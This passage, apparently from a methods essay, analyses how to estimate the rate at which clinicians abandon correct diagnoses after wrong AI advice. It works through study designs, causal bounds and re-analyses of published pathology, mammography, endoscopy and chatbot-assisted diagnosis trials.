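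A researcher can also check whether the washout worked. In one part of the experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists assessed 60 patients' chest X-rays in each of four sessions, at least two weeks apart. The AI's prediction and the patient's clinical history were shown in some sessions but not others. The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session. Two weeks therefore seems to be enough for a long series of fairly routine X-rays, though clinicians might remember a small set of striking cases for longer.

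The order of the sessions matters too. Clinicians who start with the AI may remember its wrong answer and repeat it in the unaided session. Their unaided judgement then counts as wrong, and the reading drops out of the denominator. This is most likely to happen with the clinicians who were most swayed by the AI, so the estimate of θ is too low. Having everyone start without the AI prevents this, but then the effect of the advice is mixed with any effects of practice, boredom or fatigue in the second session.

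Most crossover studies randomise whether clinicians first read the cases with or without AI. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) did so with a 28-day washout. Randomising the order is the right choice for comparing average accuracy. For estimating θ, there is a good case for having everyone start unaided and adding a group that reads the cases twice without AI, to measure how much judgements change between sessions anyway.

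Crossover studies also lose participants between sessions. Of the 68 participants in *Ground Truth Bias*, 17 did not return for the second session. In the colposcopy study, 71 doctors signed up and 38 completed both rounds. A clinician who misses a session contributes no at-risk readings, and those who return may be more diligent than those who don't.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two designs, in which radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then the same 50 with it. Because the readings without AI came first, the radiologists had no earlier AI predictions to remember. But the researchers acknowledge that this design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case a second time.

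### The pathologists' 7%

In the crossover study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, every participant judged 20 tissue images without AI first. After a two-week washout, they judged the same images with AI. Thirty-one people completed the first round and 28 returned for the second. Those who returned were 25 pathologists, two residents and one staff member who was not a physician. The AI was a real model, trained on one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

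In the 560 assisted readings, the participants moved from their own side of the 25% threshold to the AI's 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Dividing 38 by 560 gives the published automation bias rate of about 7%.

We would have to divide the 38 by the number of at-risk readings alone to get θ, but neither this paper nor the earlier, shorter one reports that number.

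We can still narrow it down. All 28 people saw the same 20 images, so each image on which the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of 25% produced 28 readings with wrong advice. The table shows what the 38 switches would imply for different numbers of such images. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the pathologists' first estimates were correct in 80% of those readings.

| Images with wrong advice | Readings with wrong advice | Lowest possible θ | θ if 80% were right at first |
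|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 34% | 42% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% | 28% |
| 8 | 224 | 17% | 21% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 17% |

The AI was highly accurate on about half the images, so it probably gave wrong advice on no more than ten. If so, the observed θ was at least 14%, twice the published rate, and could have been several times higher.

The same problem affects Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. The pathologists did so in only 67 of the 560 readings, but the AI presumably agreed with them in many of those readings. If it disagreed with them in 150, for example, they accepted its suggestion in about 45% of those cases, which would not suggest reluctance.

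The answer should be in the data published with the paper. A full calculation needs the first estimate, the AI's estimate, the assisted estimate and the true percentage for every pair of readings, with codes identifying the participant and the image.

In the shorter paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found the 38 switches by selecting readings in which the first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong and the assisted estimate was wrong. Repeating the selection without the last condition gives the denominator of θ.

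### The countdown

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown, because pathologists often work under time pressure. There were 19 harmful switches in 280 readings with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though they concede there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

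Another reason for caution is that the countdown may have reduced the denominator, the number of correct first estimates that could be abandoned. It also applied in the unaided round, where it raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If the pathologists had 110 at-risk readings without the countdown and 95 with it, the 19 switches would represent a θ of 17% without the countdown and 20% with it.

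Errors after a harmful switch were larger on average under time pressure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Errors varied widely within each group of 19, and the 8.4-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if we treat the readings as independent.

There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when they were short of time. In Rosbach et al., average reliance across all assisted readings, on a scale from zero to one, rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But that average includes readings where the AI's advice was right as well as those where it was wrong.

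### Changes that would have happened anyway

Nobody in the pathology study read the images twice without the AI, so we do not know how many of the 38 switches were due to the advice.

The lack of such a group also weakens the evidence for anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each assisted estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. The researchers interpret the second weight as the AI's influence, but part of it would probably have appeared even if the AI's estimate had been hidden. The AI's estimates and the pathologists' second estimates both follow the true percentage to some extent, so they tend to agree anyway, and the first estimates are too imprecise to account for all of this agreement.

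A training programme shows how often pathologists change their answers without any AI advice. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, a protein doctors test for when deciding who should receive immunotherapy. They scored the same 15 samples on two days, which produced 4,441 pairs of scores. The two scores fell on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off in 8.6% of pairs, and on opposite sides of a 1% cut-off in 4.1%. Fairly similar numbers of scores moved up and down.

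These figures count changes across the cut-off in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If the pathologists were equally accurate on both days, the two kinds of change were equally common, so about 4.3% of all pairs went from right to wrong at the 50% cut-off. If 90% of the first scores were right, just under 5% of those became wrong (4.3 ÷ 90).

Even 5% may be too low for a study of wrong AI advice. The two sets of scores came from the same training course, and some pathologists may have remembered their first scores. Images that an AI gets wrong are also likely to be harder than average for people.

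### Correcting for inconsistency

If a study does include a group that rereads cases without the AI, the correction is simple. Let s₁ be the share of initially correct answers that are wrong on the second reading when the AI gives wrong advice. Let s₀ be the same share when clinicians reread the same cases without any advice. Then

θ = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Suppose that s₁ is 30% and s₀ is 10%. Out of 100 readings with a correct first answer and wrong advice, ten would have gone wrong on the second reading even without the AI, and the other 90 would have been right again. Thirty went wrong in total, so the advice accounts for 20 errors among those 90, and the corrected θ is 20/90, or 22%. Subtracting 10 from 30 gives 20%, which is slightly too low because the denominator still includes the ten readings in which the clinician had no correct judgement to abandon on the second reading.

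The correction moves the estimate from the observed θ towards the counterfactual θ. When there are more than two possible answers, it gives a corrected right-to-wrong rate instead of θ.

The formula assumes that wrong advice never prevents a mistake the clinician would otherwise have made. This is usually reasonable when there are only two possible answers, since the AI is then recommending that same mistake. It is less safe when there are many, because a doctor who is leaning towards a wrong diagnosis might see an implausible suggestion from the AI, look at the case again and return to the right one.

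If such rescues happen, the formula underestimates θ. In the example, suppose the advice rescued five of the ten clinicians who would have slipped. Then five of the 30 wrong answers were ordinary slips, the advice caused the other 25, and θ is 25/90, or 28%. If it rescued all ten, θ is 30/90, or 33%. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that θ is between 22% and 33%.

For the correction to work, s₀ has to come from the cases on which the AI was wrong, with the same kind of clinicians and the same interval between readings. A general figure for inconsistency in the specialty is a poor substitute, but it can show how much the correction might change the estimate. In the study by Roser and colleagues, 29% of the endoscopists' at-risk readings ended in a wrong answer. The corrected θ is about 25% if 5% of at-risk readings would have ended that way without the AI, and about 21% if 10%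 would have.

One public dataset, Collab-CXR, provides nearly everything needed to estimate θ. It contains the chest X-ray assessments from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, including the radiologists' probabilities for each finding, the AI's predictions and a reference standard based on five experts. Of its 227 radiologists, 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, uses the data to study who gains most from AI but does not report θ.

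For 33 of these radiologists, the data also contain two assessments of each patient without the AI, which could give a rough estimate of s₀. The radiologist had the patient's clinical history as well as the X-ray for one assessment, but only the X-ray for the other. Some answers will change because of the extra information, so the estimate of s₀ would probably be too high and the corrected θ too low.

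## What can be inferred when no reading is observed both ways

In many trials, no clinician judges the same case with and without the AI. Researchers use a parallel-group design, giving each condition different clinicians or different cases and comparing average accuracy. This avoids some problems of the paired designs, because nobody can remember a case from an earlier session or feel bound by a first answer, and ordinary inconsistency affects both groups alike. The comparison also concerns the counterfactual version of θ. But researchers can't tell from it how many correct judgements the wrong advice overturned, because very different numbers of switches can produce the same two averages.

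Suppose that doctors working alone get 80% of a set of cases right, and that similar doctors who receive wrong advice on the same cases get 50% right. The advice has reduced the number of right answers by 30 per 100 readings. The table shows some of the ways this could happen.

| Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Right either way | Wrong either way | Share of right answers overturned |
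|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 of 80 = 38% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 of 80 = 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 of 80 = 63% |

In the top row, the advice only does harm. In the bottom row, it overturns 50 right answers but also leads to a right answer in 20 readings that the doctor alone would have got wrong. Wrong advice might correct a doctor who distrusts the AI and so rejects its answer, or who looks again at a spot the AI marked and notices what is really there.

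### Deriving the bounds

Write p₀ for accuracy without the AI and p₁ for accuracy with wrong advice on comparable cases. Let x be the share of all readings in which the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, and y the share in which it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then

p₁ = p₀ − x + y, so x = (p₀ − p₁) + y

Since y can't be negative, x is at least p₀ − p₁. It also can't be larger than p₀, because the advice can only overturn answers that would have been right, or larger than 1 − p₁, because every overturned answer ends up wrong. Dividing by p₀ turns these limits into limits on the share of correct judgements that end wrong:

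max(0, (p₀ − p₁)/p₀) ≤ share overturned ≤ min(1, (1 − p₁)/p₀)

The share equals the lower bound if wrong advice never leads a clinician to correct an error. The correction for inconsistency in the previous section relies on the same assumption, and its range of 22% to 33% matches these bounds when p₀ is 90% and p₁ is 70%.

In the theory of causation, this share is a "probability of sufficiency". *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) defines it as P(Yₓ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), the probability that treatment X would have produced outcome Y in a case that had neither. Here X is wrong advice and Y is a wrong final answer. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain that frequency data can bound such a probability but generally can't determine its exact value. They also show that an estimate that assumes the treatment never prevents the outcome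 is still a valid lower bound when that assumption is false.

With more than two possible answers, the share overturned is the right-to-wrong rate, and bounding θ also requires q, the share of clinicians shown wrong advice who gave the AI's answer. Clinicians who would have been wrong anyway contribute at most 1 − p₀ to q, so θ is at least (q + p₀ − 1)/p₀, or zero if that is negative, and at most q/p₀, or one if that is smaller. If 80% of doctors are right alone and 40% give the AI's wrong answer when they see it, θ is between 25% and 50%.

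We can test the bounds on the endoscopy data because we have the actual count of switches. In the 154 readings where the AI was wrong, the endoscopists' first judgement was right 70 times and their final judgement 55 times. From those two totals alone, we could infer only that between 21% and 100% of the correct first judgements were overturned. The actual share was 29% (20 of 70), which is near the bottom of that range because only five readings went from wrong to right.

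Average accuracy can stay the same while clinicians abandon many right answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. On the scans with these false marks, the very experienced readers correctly chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 19 of 30 with it. The AI may have changed none of these ratings, or it may have led readers to abandon 11 of the 19 correct ratings and correct all 11 wrong ones, in which case it overturned 58% of the correct ratings. Every reader saw every scan both ways, so the researchers could settle the question by publishing the paired ratings.

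### Narrowing the range

When wrong advice lowers accuracy, the bounds differ by the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀, divided by p₀. The range is therefore narrow if clinicians are nearly always right on their own. If they are right 95% of the time unaided, the bounds are at most about five percentage points apart. A researcher who can only run a parallel-group trial could narrow the range by choosing cases that clinicians rarely get wrong, although θ may well be lower for easy cases than for hard ones.

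The upper bound also falls if we assume that clinicians who would have been right alone are at least as likely to be right after wrong advice as those who would have been wrong alone. This is presumably true, because the first group tends to be more skilled or to have easier cases. The share of right answers overturned then can't exceed the overall error rate with wrong advice, 1 − p₁. The assumption holds easily for the endoscopists. When the advice was wrong, they ended up right in 71% of the readings they had first got right and in 6% of those they had first got wrong. The assumption would lower their upper bound from 100% to 64%, and the bound in the example with 80% and 50% from 63% to 50%.

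Researchers can also calculate the bounds separately for different kinds of case or clinician and then combine them. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds this way, and *What's the Harm?* (2022) does the same for the share of people a treatment harms. Suppose half the cases in our example are easy, with accuracy falling from 100% to 70%, and half are hard, with accuracy falling from 60% to 30%. The overall averages are still 80% and 50%. For every 100 easy readings, clinicians must have abandoned exactly 30 right answers, because they had no wrong ones to correct. For every 100 hard readings, they abandoned between 30 and 60. Combining the two groups puts the share of right answers abandoned between 38% and 56%, instead of between 38% and 63%.

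Splitting the data into groups raises the lower bound only if wrong advice raises accuracy in some of them. In small groups, this will often happen by chance, so splitting too finely makes the lower bound look higher than it is.

One more number can replace the range with an exact figure. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study decisions with two possible answers, and show that the switching rate S, the share of decisions the AI changes, depends on how often a person is right both with and without it:

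S = P(right alone) + P(right with AI) − 2 × P(right both ways)

Combining this with p₀ − p₁ = x − y gives

share overturned = (S + p₀ − p₁) / 2p₀

If wrong advice changed 40% of the answers in our example, it overturned (40 + 80 − 50)/160, or 44%, of the right ones. The formula is useful for sequential studies, which often report accuracy before and after the advice and how many answers changed, but not the direction of the changes. All three numbers must come from cases where the AI was wrong. Applied to all 1,034 endoscopy readings, the formula correctly gives 31 right-to-wrong changes, but 11 of these followed right advice.

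In a parallel-group trial, nobody observes S directly. Kong and colleagues can calculate it from a model in which the person and the AI have partly overlapping evidence and the person takes a weighted sum of the two. A researcher could estimate θ similarly, but the result would depend on the model as well as the data.

### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on wrong AI advice come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists in the experiment assigned each mammogram to a category of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast findings that helps determine the next steps in care. The supposed AI's suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

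If we treat accuracy with right suggestions as p₀ and accuracy with wrong suggestions as p₁, we get these bounds:

| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% to 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% to 92% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% to 66% |

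These numbers do not measure a fall from the radiologists' normal accuracy. p₀ should be accuracy without any suggestion, which Dratsch and colleagues did not measure. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) makes clear that the "almost 80%" for inexperienced radiologists comes from cases in which the supposed AI was right.

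Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, who would then have done worse alone, so the lower bounds in the table are too high. If very experienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time without a suggestion, the lower bound falls from 45% to 30%. The upper bound rises from 66% to 84%, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by a smaller number of answers that would have been right.

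The lower bound for inexperienced radiologists is harder to explain away. They were right only a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Even if their accuracy without the AI were only 50%, wrong suggestions must have overturned at least 60% of their correct ratings, assuming the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so some of those radiologists may have switched to a wrong category that the AI had not suggested.

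θ is probably higher for inexperienced radiologists than for very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues found directly that inexperienced radiologists were more inclined to follow suggestions that overstated the category. The two groups' ranges in the table also don't overlap, but that gap depends on the comparator. If accuracy without suggestions was 60% for the inexperienced and 75% for the very experienced, the ranges become 67% to 100% and 39% to 73%, which overlap.

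*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. It concludes that the experiment shows susceptibility but not the size of the effect in routine screening.

### Studies that measured unaided accuracy

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include an unaided baseline. In this study, 457 American hospital clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing each patient's respiratory failure. They assessed two written cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

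The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time alone. The biased predictions reduced this by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. The share of correct judgements overturned was therefore between 15% and 52%. The upper limit falls to 38% if clinicians who would have been right alone were at least as good at resisting bad advice as those who would have been wrong.

These bounds assume that every biased prediction was wrong, which may not have been the case. MDedge reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by all assessments, and each patient required three assessments. A model biased about pneumonia could still be right about heart failure. Suppose the biased predictions were wrong for only one assessment in three, and accuracy on the other two stayed at 73%. Accuracy on the wrong predictions would have to be about 39% to produce the published average, and the range would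 be 46% to 83%. To calculate useful bounds, we would need accuracy for each combination of patient, diagnosis and prediction.

Some clinicians also saw images meant to explain the AI's predictions. Their accuracy with the biased model was 63.9%, which implies that they abandoned between 12% and 49% of their correct judgements. The difference in accuracy from the group without explanations was about two points, which could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference would not have proved that explanations made clinicians less likely to abandon correct judgements, because the explanations might instead have helped more clinicians correct wrong ones.

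*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a trial in Japan that compared doctors who had a written case and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses with doctors who had only the written case. Doctors could write down three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as correct if one of them was right. When the AI's list omitted the right diagnosis, doctors with the list were correct in 27 of 88 readings and doctors without it in 34 of 88.

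*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on a different kind of AI error, in which ten British breast-screening readers looked for cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity, the proportion of cancers they detected, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Treating these medians as averages gives a rough idea of how many detections may have been lost because the AI did not flag the cancer.

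The table applies the bounds to all these studies and to the endoscopy data.

| Study | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Lower bound | Upper bound if 1 − p₁ applies | Upper bound without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | 73% | 62% | 15% | 38% | 52% |
| Diagnosis-list trial | 39% | 31% | 21% | 69% | 100% |
| Breast cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 45% | 61% | 86% |
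| Aneurysm study, inexperienced | 63% | 23% | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Aneurysm study, moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | 22% | 53% | 89% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced | 63% | 63% | 0% | 37% | 58% |
| Endoscopy (actual figure 29%) | 45% | 36% | 21% | 64% | 100% |

Most of the ranges are too wide for comparing studies. The bounds also treat the averages as exact, although several come from very few readings. In the diagnosis-list trial, for example, the difference between 34 and 27 correct answers could easily be due to chance, so the data are compatible with a lower bound of zero.

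### A control group with error-free advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases, and the other half received the recommendations unmodified.

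The doctors who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the control group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). This is good evidence that wrong advice worsened the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but the difference can't be converted into θ.

One obstacle to inferring how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis is the way the trial scored them. The registration for *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that awards points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that support or oppose each one, for the diagnosis the doctor considers most likely and for sensible next steps. The maximum seems to be 23 points per case, with two for the most likely diagnosis. A doctor could abandon the correct diagnosis and lose only those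 two points, or keep it and lose many more for poor reasoning. An average loss of 14 percentage points could therefore come from a few switches that lost many points or from a slight decline in every doctor's work.

The researchers also reported how often the doctor's top diagnosis was correct, which is much closer to what we need. It was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with flawed recommendations. The 76.1% covers all six cases, three of which had correct advice. If doctors in both groups did equally well when the advice was correct, accuracy with wrong advice was about 62%, since the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%.

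Even so, the control group can't supply p₀, because its doctors had ChatGPT too, and some of them presumably named the right diagnosis only because ChatGPT suggested it. The difference between 62% and 90.5% therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the benefit from right advice. That difference is 32% of 90.5%, so at least 32% of the answers that are right with right advice would be wrong with wrong advice. If doctors without ChatGPT would have been right 70% of the time, wrong advice overturned between 12% and 55% of their correct judgements. If they would have been right 60% of the time, the lower bound is zero.

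NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who never saw a wrong recommendation couldn't have adopted it, so the averages across all participants understate its effect on those who did see it. Those averages may be relevant for a hospital that makes consultation optional, but θ concerns clinicians who have seen the recommendation.

A third group of doctors with no access to ChatGPT would have supplied the missing baseline. The trial's control group makes sense because the trial was designed to compare flawed with error-free advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm.

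### Inferring acceptance from a control group

Some researchers estimate reliance from separate groups without reporting a range. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied how often people accept advice that contradicts their own judgement, using ten datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. In six datasets, the same people had answered with and without AI advice, so the researchers could count acceptances directly. In the other four, they inferred acceptances from a control group.

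Their method takes one case at a time:

1. Find the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. This is the potential for change.
2. Find how much further the group with advice moved towards the AI's answer. This is the actual change.
3. Divide the actual change by the potential change, then average the results over cases, separately for right and wrong advice.

In a task with two possible answers, the potential for change in a wrong-advice case is p₀, so the method gives (p₀ − p₁)/p₀, which is the lower bound. If eight out of ten people in the control group get a case right, and six out of ten do so with wrong advice, the method gives an acceptance rate of 25%. The true rate could be as high as 50%, if four of the eight who would have been right switched to the wrong answer and the two who would have been wrong switched to the right one.

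The method also has a rule for awkward cases. When the group with advice moved away from the AI, or the ratio exceeded one, Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero. Their reasoning is that such people rejected the advice, but the rule makes the average too high. Suppose everyone ignores the AI, and the groups differ only by chance:

| Case | Right in control group | Right with wrong advice | Ratio | After the zero rule |
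|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 25% | 25% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −33% | 0% |

Both groups got seven of ten answers right, but the method gives an average acceptance rate of 12.5% because the rule removes chance differences in one direction and keeps those in the other. With five people per group, each with an 80% chance of being right on every case, the method would give a rate of about 10% on average even if everyone ignored the AI. In one of the datasets, each hotel review had only five ratings in the control group. The problem shrinks as more people judge each case.

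Berger and colleagues also recorded an acceptance rate of zero when everyone in the control group agreed with the AI, which pulls the average down. If the AI was wrong, nobody in the control group had a correct judgement to abandon, so the case provides no information about θ and should be left out. If this happened in a tenth of the cases and the rate in the rest was 30%, the reported average would be 27%.

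The label "wrong advice" is misleading in a dataset where ChatGPT assessed 40 news headlines, because the researchers counted "unsure" as an incorrect answer. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the 20 true headlines. By their figures, about 13 of the 19 headlines labelled as having wrong advice therefore had no clear recommendation. Someone who changes their mind after reading that ChatGPT is unsure may have made a mistake, but has not adopted a wrong answer from it.

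Across all ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people kept their correct judgement in 80% of cases where the AI wrongly disagreed, and adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it rightly disagreed. The first figure implies a harmful switch rate of about 20%, but it combines direct counts with inferred ones. All four medical datasets have direct counts, so separate figures for them would avoid the problems of inference.

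For the others, adding up the differences over all wrong-advice cases before dividing, with negative ones included, would remove the distortion caused by the zero rules.

pooled lower bound = sum of (p₀ − p₁) ÷ sum of p₀

For cases A and B, this correctly gives zero. A case that nobody in the control group got right adds nothing to the denominator, and a case that most people got right counts for more than one that few did, as in a direct count of at-risk readings.

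## Choosing cases, AI errors and the reference standard

Whichever design a researcher uses, θ is an average over the cases and AI errors in that study. Different X-rays, or a different way of producing the wrong advice, can change θ even if the clinicians stay the same. The researcher also has to decide whose answer counts as correct, which determines both whether the clinician was right at first and whether the AI was wrong.

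### Real errors and planted errors

A researcher can show clinicians a real model's mistakes, or write wrong recommendations and present them as the AI's. Real mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of image-recognition network on a public collection of magnified skin images. All five misclassified the same 823 images, when chance would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They were correct 30% of the time on the difficult images and 66% on the others. Images that all five networks misclassify are an extreme case, so the gap would probably be smaller for one model's errors.

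When errors overlap like this, a study yields few at-risk readings. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without a real model, four weeks apart. The model was wrong on 15 cases, 13 of which were in the third of cases that the pathologists found hardest without it. With eight pathologists, those 15 cases produced 120 readings with wrong advice. The pathologists' unaided answer was right in only 34 of these (28%), compared with 83% of all readings. They switched to the model's wrong answer in 12 of the 34, so the observed θ was 35%. If the model's errors had been on typical cases, there would have been about 100 at-risk readings instead of 34, and θ might have been quite different.

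*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares this with a classic software experiment, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were harder than others. The paper proposes that hospitals audit a model before adopting it, by having clinicians judge local cases unaided and running the model on the same cases. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the model is wrong in 75, and the clinician is right in 60 of those, which are the at-risk readings. A researcher who runs this audit first will know roughly how many at-risk readings to expect from natural errors.

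Some real AI errors are easy to spot. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. This count leaves out any errors that most of the radiologists shared with the AI, so it does not show how common easy errors were among all the AI's errors.

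Planted errors give the researcher more control. Goddard could assign wrong advice to cases at random, so those cases were no harder on average than the rest. But planted errors are hard to make realistic. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, the simulated AI picked a wrong diagnosis at random, and some of its choices were presumably easy to dismiss, which would make θ too low. A researcher can also make errors too persuasive by choosing the most tempting wrong answer in every case. In the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, the inserted errors were clinically significant, according to NEJM Clinician. A real chatbot's errors would include many that matter less.

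In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, the researchers avoided obvious mistakes and planted errors that an AI could plausibly make by misreading the task, overgeneralising or reasoning incompletely. They acknowledge that the types of error differed between tasks, which may have affected how people responded.

Experts can check whether planted errors are realistic. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, a panel classified each of the chatbot's wrong diagnoses as plausible or implausible. A researcher could mix planted errors with real ones, ask experts who don't know which are which to rate how plausible each one is, and drop planted errors until the two sets have similar ratings.

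A good compromise is to use a model's real errors but include more of them than clinicians would normally see. If the study includes a larger share of the model's missed diseases than of its false alarms, the researcher should weight the results to restore the natural balance. A chatbot's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the researcher should store one answer per case so that every clinician sees the same error.

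### How often the AI is wrong

Guo's model was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, so just 34 of the 5,264 pairs of readings were at risk. Researchers usually get more at-risk pairs by making the AI err more often, as Goddard did with an error rate of 30%. θ is defined so that the error rate has no arithmetical effect on it, but the rate may still affect θ if people trust an AI less when it is often wrong.

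In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people the option of using an AI to generate diagrams. The AI made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard tasks. The participants weren't clinicians, but the drop in use suggests that a study with many AI errors could underestimate θ for a clinic where errors are rare.

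The effect may be weaker when clinicians never learn the right answers, as in many reading studies. They can then detect an error only if they disagree with the advice, so mostly those who already know the answer will notice a high error rate. A researcher could measure the effect by giving two groups the same cases with wrong advice but different numbers of cases with right advice. Any difference in θ would then come from how often the AI was wrong, not which errors it made.

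The position of the errors among the cases could also matter. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with a run of correct suggestions, which probably made the later wrong ones more convincing. That may be realistic for a hospital where doctors have used a reliable system for months, but less so for one that has just installed it. Unless early trust is part of the research question, it is better to randomise the position of the errors and check whether clinicians switch more often later in the session.

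Researchers also have to decide what proportion of patients in the study should have the disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that an unusually high proportion of cancers may subconsciously change how readily radiologists call a scan abnormal. If a study makes them more ready to suspect cancer, then before seeing the AI's recommendation they will correctly read more of the cancers that the AI misses and fewer of the healthy scans that it wrongly flags. This changes which correct readings a wrong recommendation could overturn.

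### Missed disease and false alarms

An AI can wrongly call a diseased patient healthy or a healthy patient diseased, and clinicians may resist one error more than the other. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan after a chest X-ray. The radiologists read the same 90 X-rays first without AI, then with a simulated AI in three later sessions. Atalay, a chest radiologist, chose the AI's answers, which included four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

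The table shows results for the five radiologists in the analysis, from the session in which the AI only labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal and the radiologists believed its result would stay on file. The last column applies the bounds for average accuracy from the previous section.

| AI's error | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI | Correct judgements overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 97% | 67% | 31% to 34% |
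| False alarm | 49% | 14% | 71% to 100% |

Accuracy fell by a similar amount for both types of error, 30 and 35 points. But the radiologists had far fewer correct judgements to lose on the false alarms, so the share they lost was at least twice as large. They may also accept a false alarm more readily because sending a healthy patient for a scan seems safer than missing a cancer.

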